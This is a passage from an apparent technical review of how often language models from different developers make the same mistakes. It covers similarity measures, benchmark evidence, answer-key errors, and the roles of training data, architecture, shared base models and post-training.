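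*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) handles the same problem with a different baseline. It takes each model's wrong answer letters, shuffles them across the questions, and counts how often two models would then match. This accounts for a model that chooses C too often, but not for a question whose option C is especially tempting. The comparison can also rest on little data. In one case, two models from different companies shared only 12 wrong answers, and the excess over the baseline was not statistically significant.

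Tieman and Markou estimate the baseline separately for each question, using the wrong answers given by all models except the two being compared. The baseline h is the chance that two of those wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If 24 of 30 wrong answers were Sydney, 3 were Perth and 3 were Hobart, h would be (24 × 23 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (30 × 29) = 0.65. If each city were given 10 times, h would be 0.31. They average h over the questions that both of the compared models sometimes get wrong.

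Adjusting the baseline for attractive distractors lowers the corrected score only slightly. With h at 0.6 instead of 1/3, the score for A and B falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Even if all the other models always chose the same distractor, so that h was 1, it would fall only to 0.24. Most of the score comes from A and B erring together on 12 questions, instead of the 4 the formula expects because it assumes independent errors. If some questions are harder for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written software, the corrected score will be above zero even for models that have nothing else in common.

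*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) fitted a statistical model, of a kind that test designers use for exams, to the answers of 72 language models on questions from 57 subjects. One version assumed that all questions were equally hard, and another gave each question its own difficulty. The correlations between language models that remained after fitting were much weaker in the second version, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

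I think the shared errors could still be real, because a statistical model of this kind estimates a question's difficulty from the same models' answers and would count a blind spot shared by all 72 as difficulty. The question-specific baseline has a similar limitation, because the other models' mistakes may come from the same training text as A's and B's. A corrected score of zero means that a pair is no more alike than we would expect from the other models, so the two may still make correlated errors.

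Which baseline to use therefore depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether two developers' training methods make their models alike should subtract difficulty and popular distractors as far as possible. The engineer should subtract neither, because a flaw that three advisers miss does the same damage whether they miss it because it was hard to see or because their developers used the same data. The simple rate of shared wrong answers is more useful to her than any of the corrected scores. B gives the same wrong answer on 9 of A's 20 errors, so if she relies on disagreement to warn her, she will miss 45% of A's errors.

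Mistakes in the answer key, by contrast, are something everyone should remove. If the key is wrong and both models are right, they appear to share the same wrong answer. Suppose that happened on 3 of the 9 questions where A and B seemed to give the same wrong answer. Then both models would actually be wrong on 9 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 of them. Phi would fall from 0.50 to 0.43, and agreement when both are wrong from 0.75 to 0.67.

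### Free text, numbers and lists of defects

The measures above work best when every model chooses from the same short list of answers, but people rarely use language models that way. For short written answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting two answers as the same only if the text matches. They set the chance that two wrong answers match by accident to zero, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. If A and B had written their answers, the expected agreement would be 0.64 and CAPA would be 0.17/0.36 = 0.47.

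That chance is often well above zero. Many models will say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, even without a list of options. A baseline from the other models' answers still works here, and Tieman and Markou use one on mathematics problems with numerical answers. It is harder to decide when two written answers are the same. Exact matching would treat "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" as different mistakes, and it would find almost no agreement between paragraphs of advice. A researcher could ask another model to compare the answers, but that model may make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues leave measures for free text as an open problem.

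Numerical answers have no clear line between right and wrong, but they show how far off each model is and in which direction. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and people rated some of the same pairs. The study subtracted the human rating from each model's rating to get a residual, then measured shared error as the correlation between two models' residuals.

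The correlation between two models' residuals can overstate their shared error, because the human rating is part of both residuals. If a person rates a candidate two points too low, both models appear to be two points too high. If the models' own errors are independent and the human rater's errors vary as much as theirs, the residuals will have a correlation of 0.5 for this reason alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The correlation can also understate shared error, because it ignores any error that is the same for every item. If both models rate every candidate two points too high, the correlation doesn't change, so researchers should report the average error alongside it.

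*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities that are hard to look up. The researchers measured the errors of 15 models in orders of magnitude. After they subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.03 between answers in the same group, so the answers were close to conditionally independent. But the average errors, compared across questions, had a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and more robust versions gave 0.64 to 0.67. The researchers also flagged possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but found that these were not the main source of the shared error.

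Lists of defects are closest to what the engineer needs, but they are the hardest to score. Suppose she asks two models to list the flaws in a piece of code that contains 20, and each finds 12. If 8 flaws are on both lists, the models have found 16 in total, and the overlap is 8/16, or 0.5. This overlap counts shared successes, so it would be 1 if both models had found all 20 flaws, even though they would share no errors. The shared errors in her example are the 4 flaws on neither list, which she can't see.

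Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method can estimate how many flaws two models both missed in a piece of code, but it assumes that the models' findings are independent. When the models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, the estimate is too low. Suppose the code has 20 flaws and each model finds 12, with 8 in common. Together they have found 16 and missed 4, but the method estimates a total of 12 × 12 / 8 = 18, which implies that they missed only 2. Researchers can measure shared misses directly by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many both models overlook, though the result depends on whether the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones.

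## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared error come from multiple-choice tests, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same thousands of questions. When two models both get a question wrong on these tests, they choose the same wrong answer roughly two to three times as often as they would by chance. Part of that excess comes from flaws in the tests.

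### The largest comparison

Kim and colleagues used three sets of answers. The first came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second came from HELM, a Stanford benchmark project, in which 71 models from 15 companies answered 14,042 questions with four options each. In the third, 20 models from five developers rated how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs.

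When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on the HELM questions. Random choice would give 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

These rates don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more to an overseer, but the study's figures allow a rough estimate. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer on 69% of all questions, and the same wrong answer on 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed. If at least one missed a share x of the questions, they agreed on the 1 − x that both got right plus 0.24x, so 1 − 0.76x = 0.69 and x is about 0.41. They gave the same wrong answer on 0.24x, or about 9.8%, of all questions. That is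 60% of the questions both missed, so both missed about 16% of all questions, and each model erred on about 29%. The same steps work for Hugging Face.

| Two average models, A and B, from different developers | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each | 54% | 29% |
| Share of A's errors that B also gets wrong | 75% | 57% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 54% | 29% |
| Share of A's errors where B gives the same wrong answer | 30% | 34% |
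| The same, with independent errors and random wrong options | 7% | 10% |

If the engineer relied on B to contradict A, she would get no warning on about a third of A's errors. That is three to four times the rate she would see if A's and B's errors were independent.

On the résumés, the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is less certain, because people rated only 450 of the 1,800 pairs and any mistake by the human rater counts as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that doesn't depend on the human ratings. Each of 20 firms picked a model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for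 the job, so the gap may overstate the shared error, but it shows that the models ranked applicants similarly.

### Does a different company mean different errors?

Kim and colleagues used regressions to find which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different base architectures agreed 40% of the time. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, so a pair that shared both agreed about 54% of the time. Models of similar size also agreed more often. On HELM, where many developers do not disclose the architecture, sharing a developer raised the rate only 2.2 points, from 60%. On the résumés, the developer effect was about as small and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

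The reported uncertainties are tiny because 349 models make 60,726 pairs, but those pairs overlap. A single unusual model appears in 348 of them, so the regression has much less information than the number of pairs suggests. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem in their analysis by resampling whole models instead of pairs. The company effect on Hugging Face is probably real, since it is large compared with any plausible correction, but the 2.2 points on HELM are less certain.

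Models from different companies can also give nearly identical answers. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which republishes the HELM answers, lists the same accuracy for both, 0.7799. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related. The simplest explanation is that both products use the same underlying model or very similar ones, in which case using both would provide little independent checking.

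Other studies disagree about how much model family matters. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, grouped 37 models by how often they chose the same wrong options on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of more than 12,000 questions. Anthropic's models formed one group and Meta's Llama models largely formed another. Turkmen and colleagues likewise found much higher correlations within families than between them on medical questions. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an error correlation of 0.833 for two models from the same family and 0.825 for two from different families, a difference well within chance.

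The studies use different tests and define a model family differently, so their results do not necessarily conflict. A family can contain two versions of nearly the same model, or two models that a company trained years apart with different methods. The evidence suggests that avoiding closely related models removes a good deal of shared error, and that only choosing models from different companies removes much less.

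The size of the excess also seems to depend on the sample. In Bradley's data, the median pair's agreement is 13 standard deviations above chance. The median pair also had about 4,600 shared errors, and for a pair with that many, 13 standard deviations amounts to only about six extra matches per hundred shared errors. Kim and colleagues found about 30 extra per hundred on the Hugging Face questions. The two studies used different models, and their ways of collecting answers may also have differed. The average of 0.42 therefore describes one leaderboard, and other collections of models could give a much lower figure.

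### Do better models share more errors?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models across developers and found that similarity, measured with CAPA, rose with capability. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, this rate rose from about 52% for two models each one standard deviation below average accuracy to about 74% for two models each one standard deviation above it. On Hugging Face the rise was much smaller, from 39% to 45%.

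The rise on Hugging Face is also partly due to the two models having similar accuracy. The regression has a term that increases agreement by the same amount whether both models are above average or both are below. It predicts only 38% agreement between one strong and one weak model. A second measure counts same wrong answers as a share of the questions that at least one model missed. On Hugging Face, accuracy by itself had no effect on this measure, which was 26% for two strong models and for two weak ones. The share expected by chance is about 6% for the weak pair and about 4% for the strong pair, so the excess over chance was still slightly larger for the strong pair. On HELM, accuracy raised both measures.

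CAPA gives two hesitant models a lower similarity score than two confident models with the same preferences. If more capable models are also more confident, CAPA would rise with capability even if the models' favourite answers overlapped no more than before. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with several other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Both samples are old by 2026 standards. The most accurate model in the HELM data that Stanford AIMS Lab lists is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which got 88% of the questions right. Extending the trend to current models assumes that whatever made the 2024 models alike still has the same effect.

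### Evidence from newer models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* covers the most recent Claude models but is the smallest of these checks. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The Claude models answered each question ten times, and the comparison used each model's most common answer. The chance rates account for a model's preference for particular answer letters.

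| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The models also gave their shared wrong answers consistently. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed on a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 had given that answer in about 84% to 93% of its samples, and the Claude model in 70% to 87%. Asking each model the same question several times would therefore have exposed few of these errors.

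On six of the 46 questions, all four models answered incorrectly. On one of these, they all chose D where the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong. In the worst case, the key would be wrong on all six and the four models would have chosen the same answer on each. Removing the six would then leave 4 matches out of 9 for Haiku, 4 out of 8 for Sonnet and 0 out of 6 for Opus, which would no longer be clear evidence of correlated errors. The worst case is unlikely, but a sample this small cannot rule it out.

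Tieman and Markou's panel of 38 models is much larger and includes GPT-5.6 and a Grok model alongside older and smaller ones. The models answered each question five times. The questions came from ten benchmarks, including GPQA, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Wrong-answer agreement, corrected for the popularity of some wrong options, averaged about 0.14.

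To see what 0.14 means, suppose two models each err on 20% of questions, and two wrong answers to the same question match 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on about 7% of the questions that at least one of them misses. With a corrected score of 0.14, that share is about 20%. The score varied a good deal between pairs. It was about 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most similarly in answer to unrelated prompts and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote most differently. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than the correction for chance could explain.

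*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 open-weight models on rough numerical estimates, without answer options. The models made about 2.5 million estimates for 529 questions, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Only 12% to 34% of answers had the right order of magnitude, depending on the model. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by more robust measures.

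Part of that correlation arose because all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. With this trend removed, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the measure, so the models also misjudged the same individual questions in the same direction. On a second set of 500 questions, from the Science Olympiad, the correlation was 0.69, or 0.58 with the trend removed.

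An overseer who asks each model once would see somewhat less overlap, because single answers include random variation. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Consulting a second model therefore helped more than asking the first one again, though the errors still overlapped heavily. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, all the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and none was a closed commercial model, so the result may not carry over to the models the engineer would use as advisers.

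### Answers with no right option

People ask language models for advice, plans and text more often than for multiple-choice answers, and models resemble one another on these tasks too. *We're different, we're the same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that, on creative tasks, different models' responses were much more similar to each other than different people's were. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on open-ended prompts, a single model repeats itself and different models give answers with similar meanings.

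Tieman and Markou took 100 prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* work and had each of 38 models answer every prompt 50 times. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The average similarity for every pair of models was between 0.61 and 0.84. For one prompt, GPT-4o mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 based their answers on the same peanut pun.

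Similar prose is weak evidence of shared error, because most of these prompts have no wrong answer. Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs of models by how similar their open-ended answers were in meaning. The corrected wrong-answer agreement on the ten benchmarks was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. The engineer therefore can't use the similarity of her three advisers' reviews to judge whether they share a blind spot.

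Similarity in models' creative output matters more when an overseer wants ideas. If she asks three models to list ways the payment software could fail, they may return nearly the same list and leave out the same failures. None of these studies measured omissions of that kind.

### How much of the agreement comes from flawed tests?

One law question on HELM asks how a court would probably rule on a state law that makes new political candidates collect five times as many signatures as people who have run before. None of the 71 models gave the answer in the key, D. Stanford AIMS Lab shows the answers of six models, and five of them, from four developers, chose B. Either the models share a misunderstanding of constitutional law or the key is wrong, and we can't tell which from the models' answers alone.

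Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 2 questions out of 100 have wrong keys. If two models each err on 40 questions independently, they would both be wrong on about 16, so the bad keys would add little to their shared errors. If each errs on only 10, they would both be wrong on about 1, and the bad keys would supply most of their apparent shared errors. The models would seem to agree strongly in their mistakes because both gave the right answer and were marked wrong. This apparent agreement would rise with accuracy even if the models shared no real mistakes.

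The table gives a rough calculation, based on Kim and colleagues' regressions, of how many questions would need wrong answer keys to produce the rise they found on HELM. It assumes that models choose the truly correct answer as often on those questions as on the others, and that each wrong key marks a random wrong option as correct.

| Agreement when both are wrong, HELM | Weaker pair (each errs on 40%) | Average pair (29%) | Stronger pair (15%) |
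|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| If 2% of keys are wrong | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| If 5.5% of keys are wrong | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, most of the rise in agreement is real. If 5.5% are wrong, the rise disappears, although agreement stays well above the 0.33 that random choice would give. The Hugging Face figures are much less sensitive to wrong keys, because models there missed about half the questions and real errors far outnumber wrong keys. Under the same assumptions, with 5.5% wrong keys, agreement there would rise from 0.38 to 0.42 instead of from 0.39 to 0.45.

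The 5.5% comes from the study of numerical estimates, which flagged 29 of its 529 questions because the models agreed closely with each other but differed from the answer key by a factor of about 30 or more. The researchers could check four of the 29 against independent information, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error per question by about 5%, so the researchers concluded that bad answer keys were not the main source of shared error. This check measures the size of the errors and doesn't show how much their correlation would fall. The flagged share may also differ on HELM, which has different questions written by different people.

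Bradley found that all 37 models failed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. If their errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no such questions, even with each model getting 70% of the questions wrong. Across the 160 questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would give, to 100%. Many models therefore failed together but gave different answers, and an overseer comparing those answers would notice the disagreement.

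On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of those seven were flawed, because the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley calls such cases exceptional and says that most questions have a single, correctly labelled answer. Still, the more completely the models agreed against the key, the more likely the key was at fault. The seven questions are about 4% of the 160, and he does not report checking the rest, where a flawed question might have split the models between two defensible answers.

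Ambiguous questions and attractive distractors are harder to classify than wrong answer keys. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed their passages, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the three options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and left only the options, the model still chose some of them much more often than others, though not always the same ones. Since the order was random, something in the wording of the options, not their position, affected its choices.

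If the same wording attracts models from every developer, a benchmark will record shared errors that have little to do with the knowledge it was meant to test. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. These are still real errors for an overseer, but they are weaker evidence that developers' methods are making their models alike, because a tempting wrong answer would attract even models that had nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* partly supports this reading, since its correlations shrank a great deal once the analysis allowed each question its own difficulty.

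Most of the excess agreement seems to remain after accounting for these objections. Tieman and Markou still find it after allowing for popular wrong options, and it also appears in numerical estimates, which have no options. If 5.5% of HELM's answer keys were wrong, two average models would agree on about half of the questions both miss, instead of 60%. The evidence that agreement rises with capability is weaker, because the rise is small on Hugging Face and depends on an unknown rate of wrong keys on HELM. Experts could settle much of this by rechecking the questions on which strong models give the same wrong answer, which number only about 900 for a typical pair of strong models on HELM.

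## Where shared errors come from: data, architecture and post-training

Some shared errors come from the test itself. Hard questions, tempting wrong options and mistaken answer keys would make even unrelated models fail on the same questions. The rest come from something the models have in common. Researchers suspect the text developers train on, the design and size of the networks, and post-training.

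Most of the evidence is correlational. Researchers take existing models and look for what the ones with similar errors have in common. In a few natural experiments, a developer happened to change one thing and kept most others the same. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the models themselves and change one thing on purpose, give the best evidence that a factor causes shared errors, but they are rare because training large models is expensive.

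### Training data

In pretraining, a model learns to give each possible next word roughly the probability it has in the training text. Suppose 70% of the web pages on a question repeat a misconception and 30% give the right answer. A model that learned those proportions and always gave its most likely answer would repeat the misconception every time.

Two models can learn the same misconception even if their developers collected different pages. If each developer took a different random 100 of those pages, the misconception would almost certainly be in the majority in both samples. Whether both corpora are samples of the same web matters more than whether they contain the same documents. Models can also share gaps in the same way. If most public payment code ignores what happens when two payments arrive at the same instant, the engineer's three advisers may all miss that omission in new code.

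A direct test would measure how similar two developers' corpora are and compare that with how often their models err together. Most developers do not disclose their corpora, so researchers usually have to infer the similarity from the models' answers.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from competing companies about the features of 300 writing systems and collected 12,000 answers. The models attributed some features more often than the data supported and others less often, and all four deviated in nearly the same directions by nearly the same amounts. The researchers attribute this to the web, which they consider the one important thing the models share. But the models probably also have similar architectures and post-training. The researchers' baseline could also be wrong, in which case four accurate models would all seem to deviate in the same way.

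The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair of models. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture.

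However, both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, just as the résumé residuals were measured against the same human rating, so the errors correlate even if the models share nothing. Suppose two forecasters choose every probability at random between 0 and 1 without reading the question, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.083, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. Two perfect forecasters, who say 70% whenever an event really has a 70% chance, would have a correlation of 1. A correlation of about 0.8 on this measure is therefore not evidence that the three models hold the same false beliefs.

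*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a more striking similarity when models answered each other's questions about concepts that do not exist. Thirteen models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) wrote the multiple-choice questions and marked one of the four options as "correct". One question asks which celestial event announces the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The models answering saw only the question and its options, with the options shuffled.

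Nobody can know the answers, and random guessing would match the writing model's choice 25% of the time. The answering models matched it 54% of the time. In a second version, the writing model first made up a textbook paragraph about its concept and then wrote a question from it. The answering models matched its choice 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph.

Simple cues explain part of this. In the second version, the "correct" option was the longest in more than half of the questions written by most of the models. Three AI researchers who guessed at 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. Picking the option whose text a language model assigns the highest probability gave the right answer about a third of the time in the first version and about half the time in the second. The models must also have used subtler cues, which they seem to share.

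To find out where the similarity comes from, Zhou and colleagues also tested older models. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or barely above chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, did as well before instruction training as after it. Size and instruction training therefore can't be the main cause, and the researchers suspect the pretraining corpus. They could not test this because many developers, including Mistral 7B's, do not release their corpora.

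The evidence is correlational, and other things also changed between the two generations. The newer models are more capable in general, and web pages from after late 2022 include a lot of text written by chatbots. If that text is in every recent corpus, models may recognise each other's inventions because they were trained on similar ones.

The questions have no right answers, so the experiment shows that models agree on what sounds plausible, but only suggests that they share false beliefs. This still matters for an overseer, because if one adviser invents a function in a payment library, an adviser from another company may find it believable. The models were fairly good at recognising an invented concept when asked directly whether it was real. But when a question included a fifth option saying that the concept did not exist, they often chose one of the other four.

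**Missing knowledge.** Models may also share errors because their training data left them lacking the same pieces of knowledge. If so, a model should tend to get questions that need the same piece right or wrong together. Apart from the preference for certain answer letters, Ali found only a marginal excess of such groups of questions across 24 models, and traced it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and one very small model. However, this method can't detect a gap that all 24 models share, because they would all fail those questions, leaving no differences to analyse.

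Ali also found that testers can create such patterns by accident. A single model's correct and incorrect answers seemed correlated across questions only when testers used one random seed or one set of worked examples for the whole test.

**Questions seen in training.** Benchmark questions often end up on the web, and models may have learned the answers in training. Suppose half of a test's questions leaked into two models' training data. Each model gets all the leaked questions right and errs independently on 40% of the others. Each then errs on 20% of the whole test, and both err on the same 8%, where independence would give 4%. The phi coefficient between their errors is 0.25, even though the models err independently on the questions they haven't seen.

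Leaks of this kind make models look more alike in which questions they miss, but they don't explain why models choose the same wrong answer. In the forecasting study, some errors cluster at extreme values, which the researchers consider consistent with leaked outcomes for some questions. People outside the developers can't easily check whether those outcomes leaked.

### Architecture and size

Most well-known language models are transformers, and they read text in chunks that are often several letters long. This chunking makes it harder for them to count the letters in a word. Weaknesses like this would produce the same errors in separately trained models, whatever text they learned from.

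Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture share more errors, but architecture may not be the cause, because such models may also share training data or even a base model. Goel and colleagues made a better comparison using two 7-billion-parameter models from the developer of Falcon. One is a transformer, and the other uses Mamba, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary instead of looking back at every word. They compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers whose accuracy was within 5% of the Mamba model's. The table gives the CAPA similarity of each pair, where 0 means no more alike than chance.

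| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to architectures like Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse. In the first column, the two Falcon models are more alike than any other pair despite their different architectures, which supports this conclusion.

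But the table also suggests that architecture matters. Falcon Mamba is less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer is, both before and after tuning. After tuning, transformers from different companies are more alike than the two Falcon models are. A different architecture seems to reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

This natural experiment includes only one Mamba model, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion. The two Falcon models may also differ in their training text. CAPA gives low scores to models with low confidence, so Falcon Mamba could look different from the others partly because it is less confident in its answers.

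A language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that researchers can translate one model's representations into another's and that different networks behave similarly at similar depths. They think these similarities may explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes.

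There are reasons to doubt that similar representations lead models to make the same errors. If representations converge because models are learning the same facts, the models should also share more right answers, which would not make their remaining errors more alike. Two models can also represent cities and countries in the same way and still disagree about which city is the capital of Australia. Measures of similarity can rise because larger networks have more numbers to match, so researchers need to compare them with a baseline of unrelated networks. The evidence for convergence is correlational, and nobody has clearly linked convergence to particular shared errors.

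Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, offer more controlled evidence on the effect of model size. They used groups of models with the same recipe but different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and often the order of its training text. They pooled the models' predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) and measured how much better the pooled predictions were than a typical model's. That gain measures how much the models disagree. Apart from what no model could predict, the error that remains after pooling is error the models share.

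Disagreement and shared error both shrink as models grow, but shared error shrank faster in all six fitted groups. In one group, ten times as many parameters reduced disagreement by about 31% and shared error by about 42%. If disagreement made up 30% of the models' error before, it would make up about 34% afterward.

On this measure, making models larger makes their errors slightly less alike relative to the errors that remain. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared models from different developers, whose recipes may have grown more alike, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models trained by the same recipe. Size alone therefore probably does not explain the trend toward similar mistakes, so data and post-training are likelier causes.

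Their result depends on an estimate of how much of the text is unpredictable even in principle, and under some estimates the change is very small. Nobody knows whether errors in predicting the next token behave like wrong answers to questions.

### Shared base models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how much more alike two models become when they share part of their training. They trained small models that read text one character at a time, stopped at various points, and then continued training separate copies on the same remaining text in different orders. They compared the copies' disagreement with that of models trained separately from the start. The table gives the share of disagreement lost to shared training, as estimated from their fitted curve.

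| Part of training that the models share | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| First 0.5% | 8% |
| First 2.5% | 17% |
| First 12.5% | 34% |
| First 50% | 63% |
| First 90% | 82% |

The early part of training matters most. Sharing the first eighth of it removes about a third of the disagreement.

They found even less disagreement when they continued training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA copies that branched after 62.5% of training disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies whose weights could all change, and roughly 8% to 15% as much as separately trained models.

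This is controlled evidence that models with a common training history resemble each other, though it comes from small models and next-token predictions. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, their products could share many errors even if the companies are otherwise unconnected. The engineer should therefore ask which base model each adviser uses, as well as which company sells it.

The copies in this experiment continued training on the same text, whereas real post-training uses new data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether different post-training data can override the effects of a shared base model. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then tested the tuned models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing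 effect, in which people prefer a treatment described as having "90% survival" to one described as having "10% mortality".

The models' biases grouped more clearly by base model than by the instructions the models were tuned on, which suggests that the biases didn't come mainly from the instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well each model fits its group, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned on different instructions.

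The base models hardly showed some of these biases. On a test of whether a believable conclusion affects judgements of a valid argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03. After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most models still leaned in the direction of their own base model. Post-training seems to have brought out tendencies that each model had acquired in pretraining.

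This experiment is controlled, but it does not isolate the training data, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. The low score of 0.104 shows that the groups overlapped heavily. The researchers tuned with LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning, and they measured biases instead of wrong answers. Developers now do far more post-training than this, including long training on graded tasks, so post-training may change current models more than it changed these.

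### Post-training

Preference training rewards answers that human raters or AI judges like. A model that used to give several answers to a question may then give one of them almost every time. This can make models more alike, but only if they settle on the same answer.

Suppose two models are asked to name the capital of Australia, and each says Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra 40% and Perth 10%. They give the same wrong answer in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 26% of cases. If training then makes each model always give its most likely answer, they both say Sydney every time. If training instead makes one of them always say Canberra, they never give the same wrong answer.

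Some evidence suggests that post-training narrows a model's answers. In *Generative Monoculture*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the code a model writes varies less than the code in its training data. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, changing the prompt or the randomness of the output did not fix this, and the narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. These results concern one model at a time, so they don't show that different companies' models narrow towards the same answers.

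Goel and colleagues split their 130 models into base and instruction-tuned models, and compared only models of the same type from different developers. Similarity rose with capability in both groups, but more steeply among the instruction-tuned models. They think this is probably because developers tune on similar instruction data. They also checked whether better models seem more alike only because their remaining errors are on the hardest questions. Similarity was about the same for easy and difficult questions, with a slight rise for the most difficult, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

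The Falcon comparison supports the same conclusion. After tuning, pairs of models from different companies were four to seven times as similar as before, while the two Falcon models were less than twice as similar.

However, part of this may reflect CAPA's sensitivity to confidence, because instruction tuning can make models more confident. Repeating the comparison using only each model's chosen answer would help test this explanation. Post-training plausibly makes different companies' models more alike, but the evidence so far is correlational.

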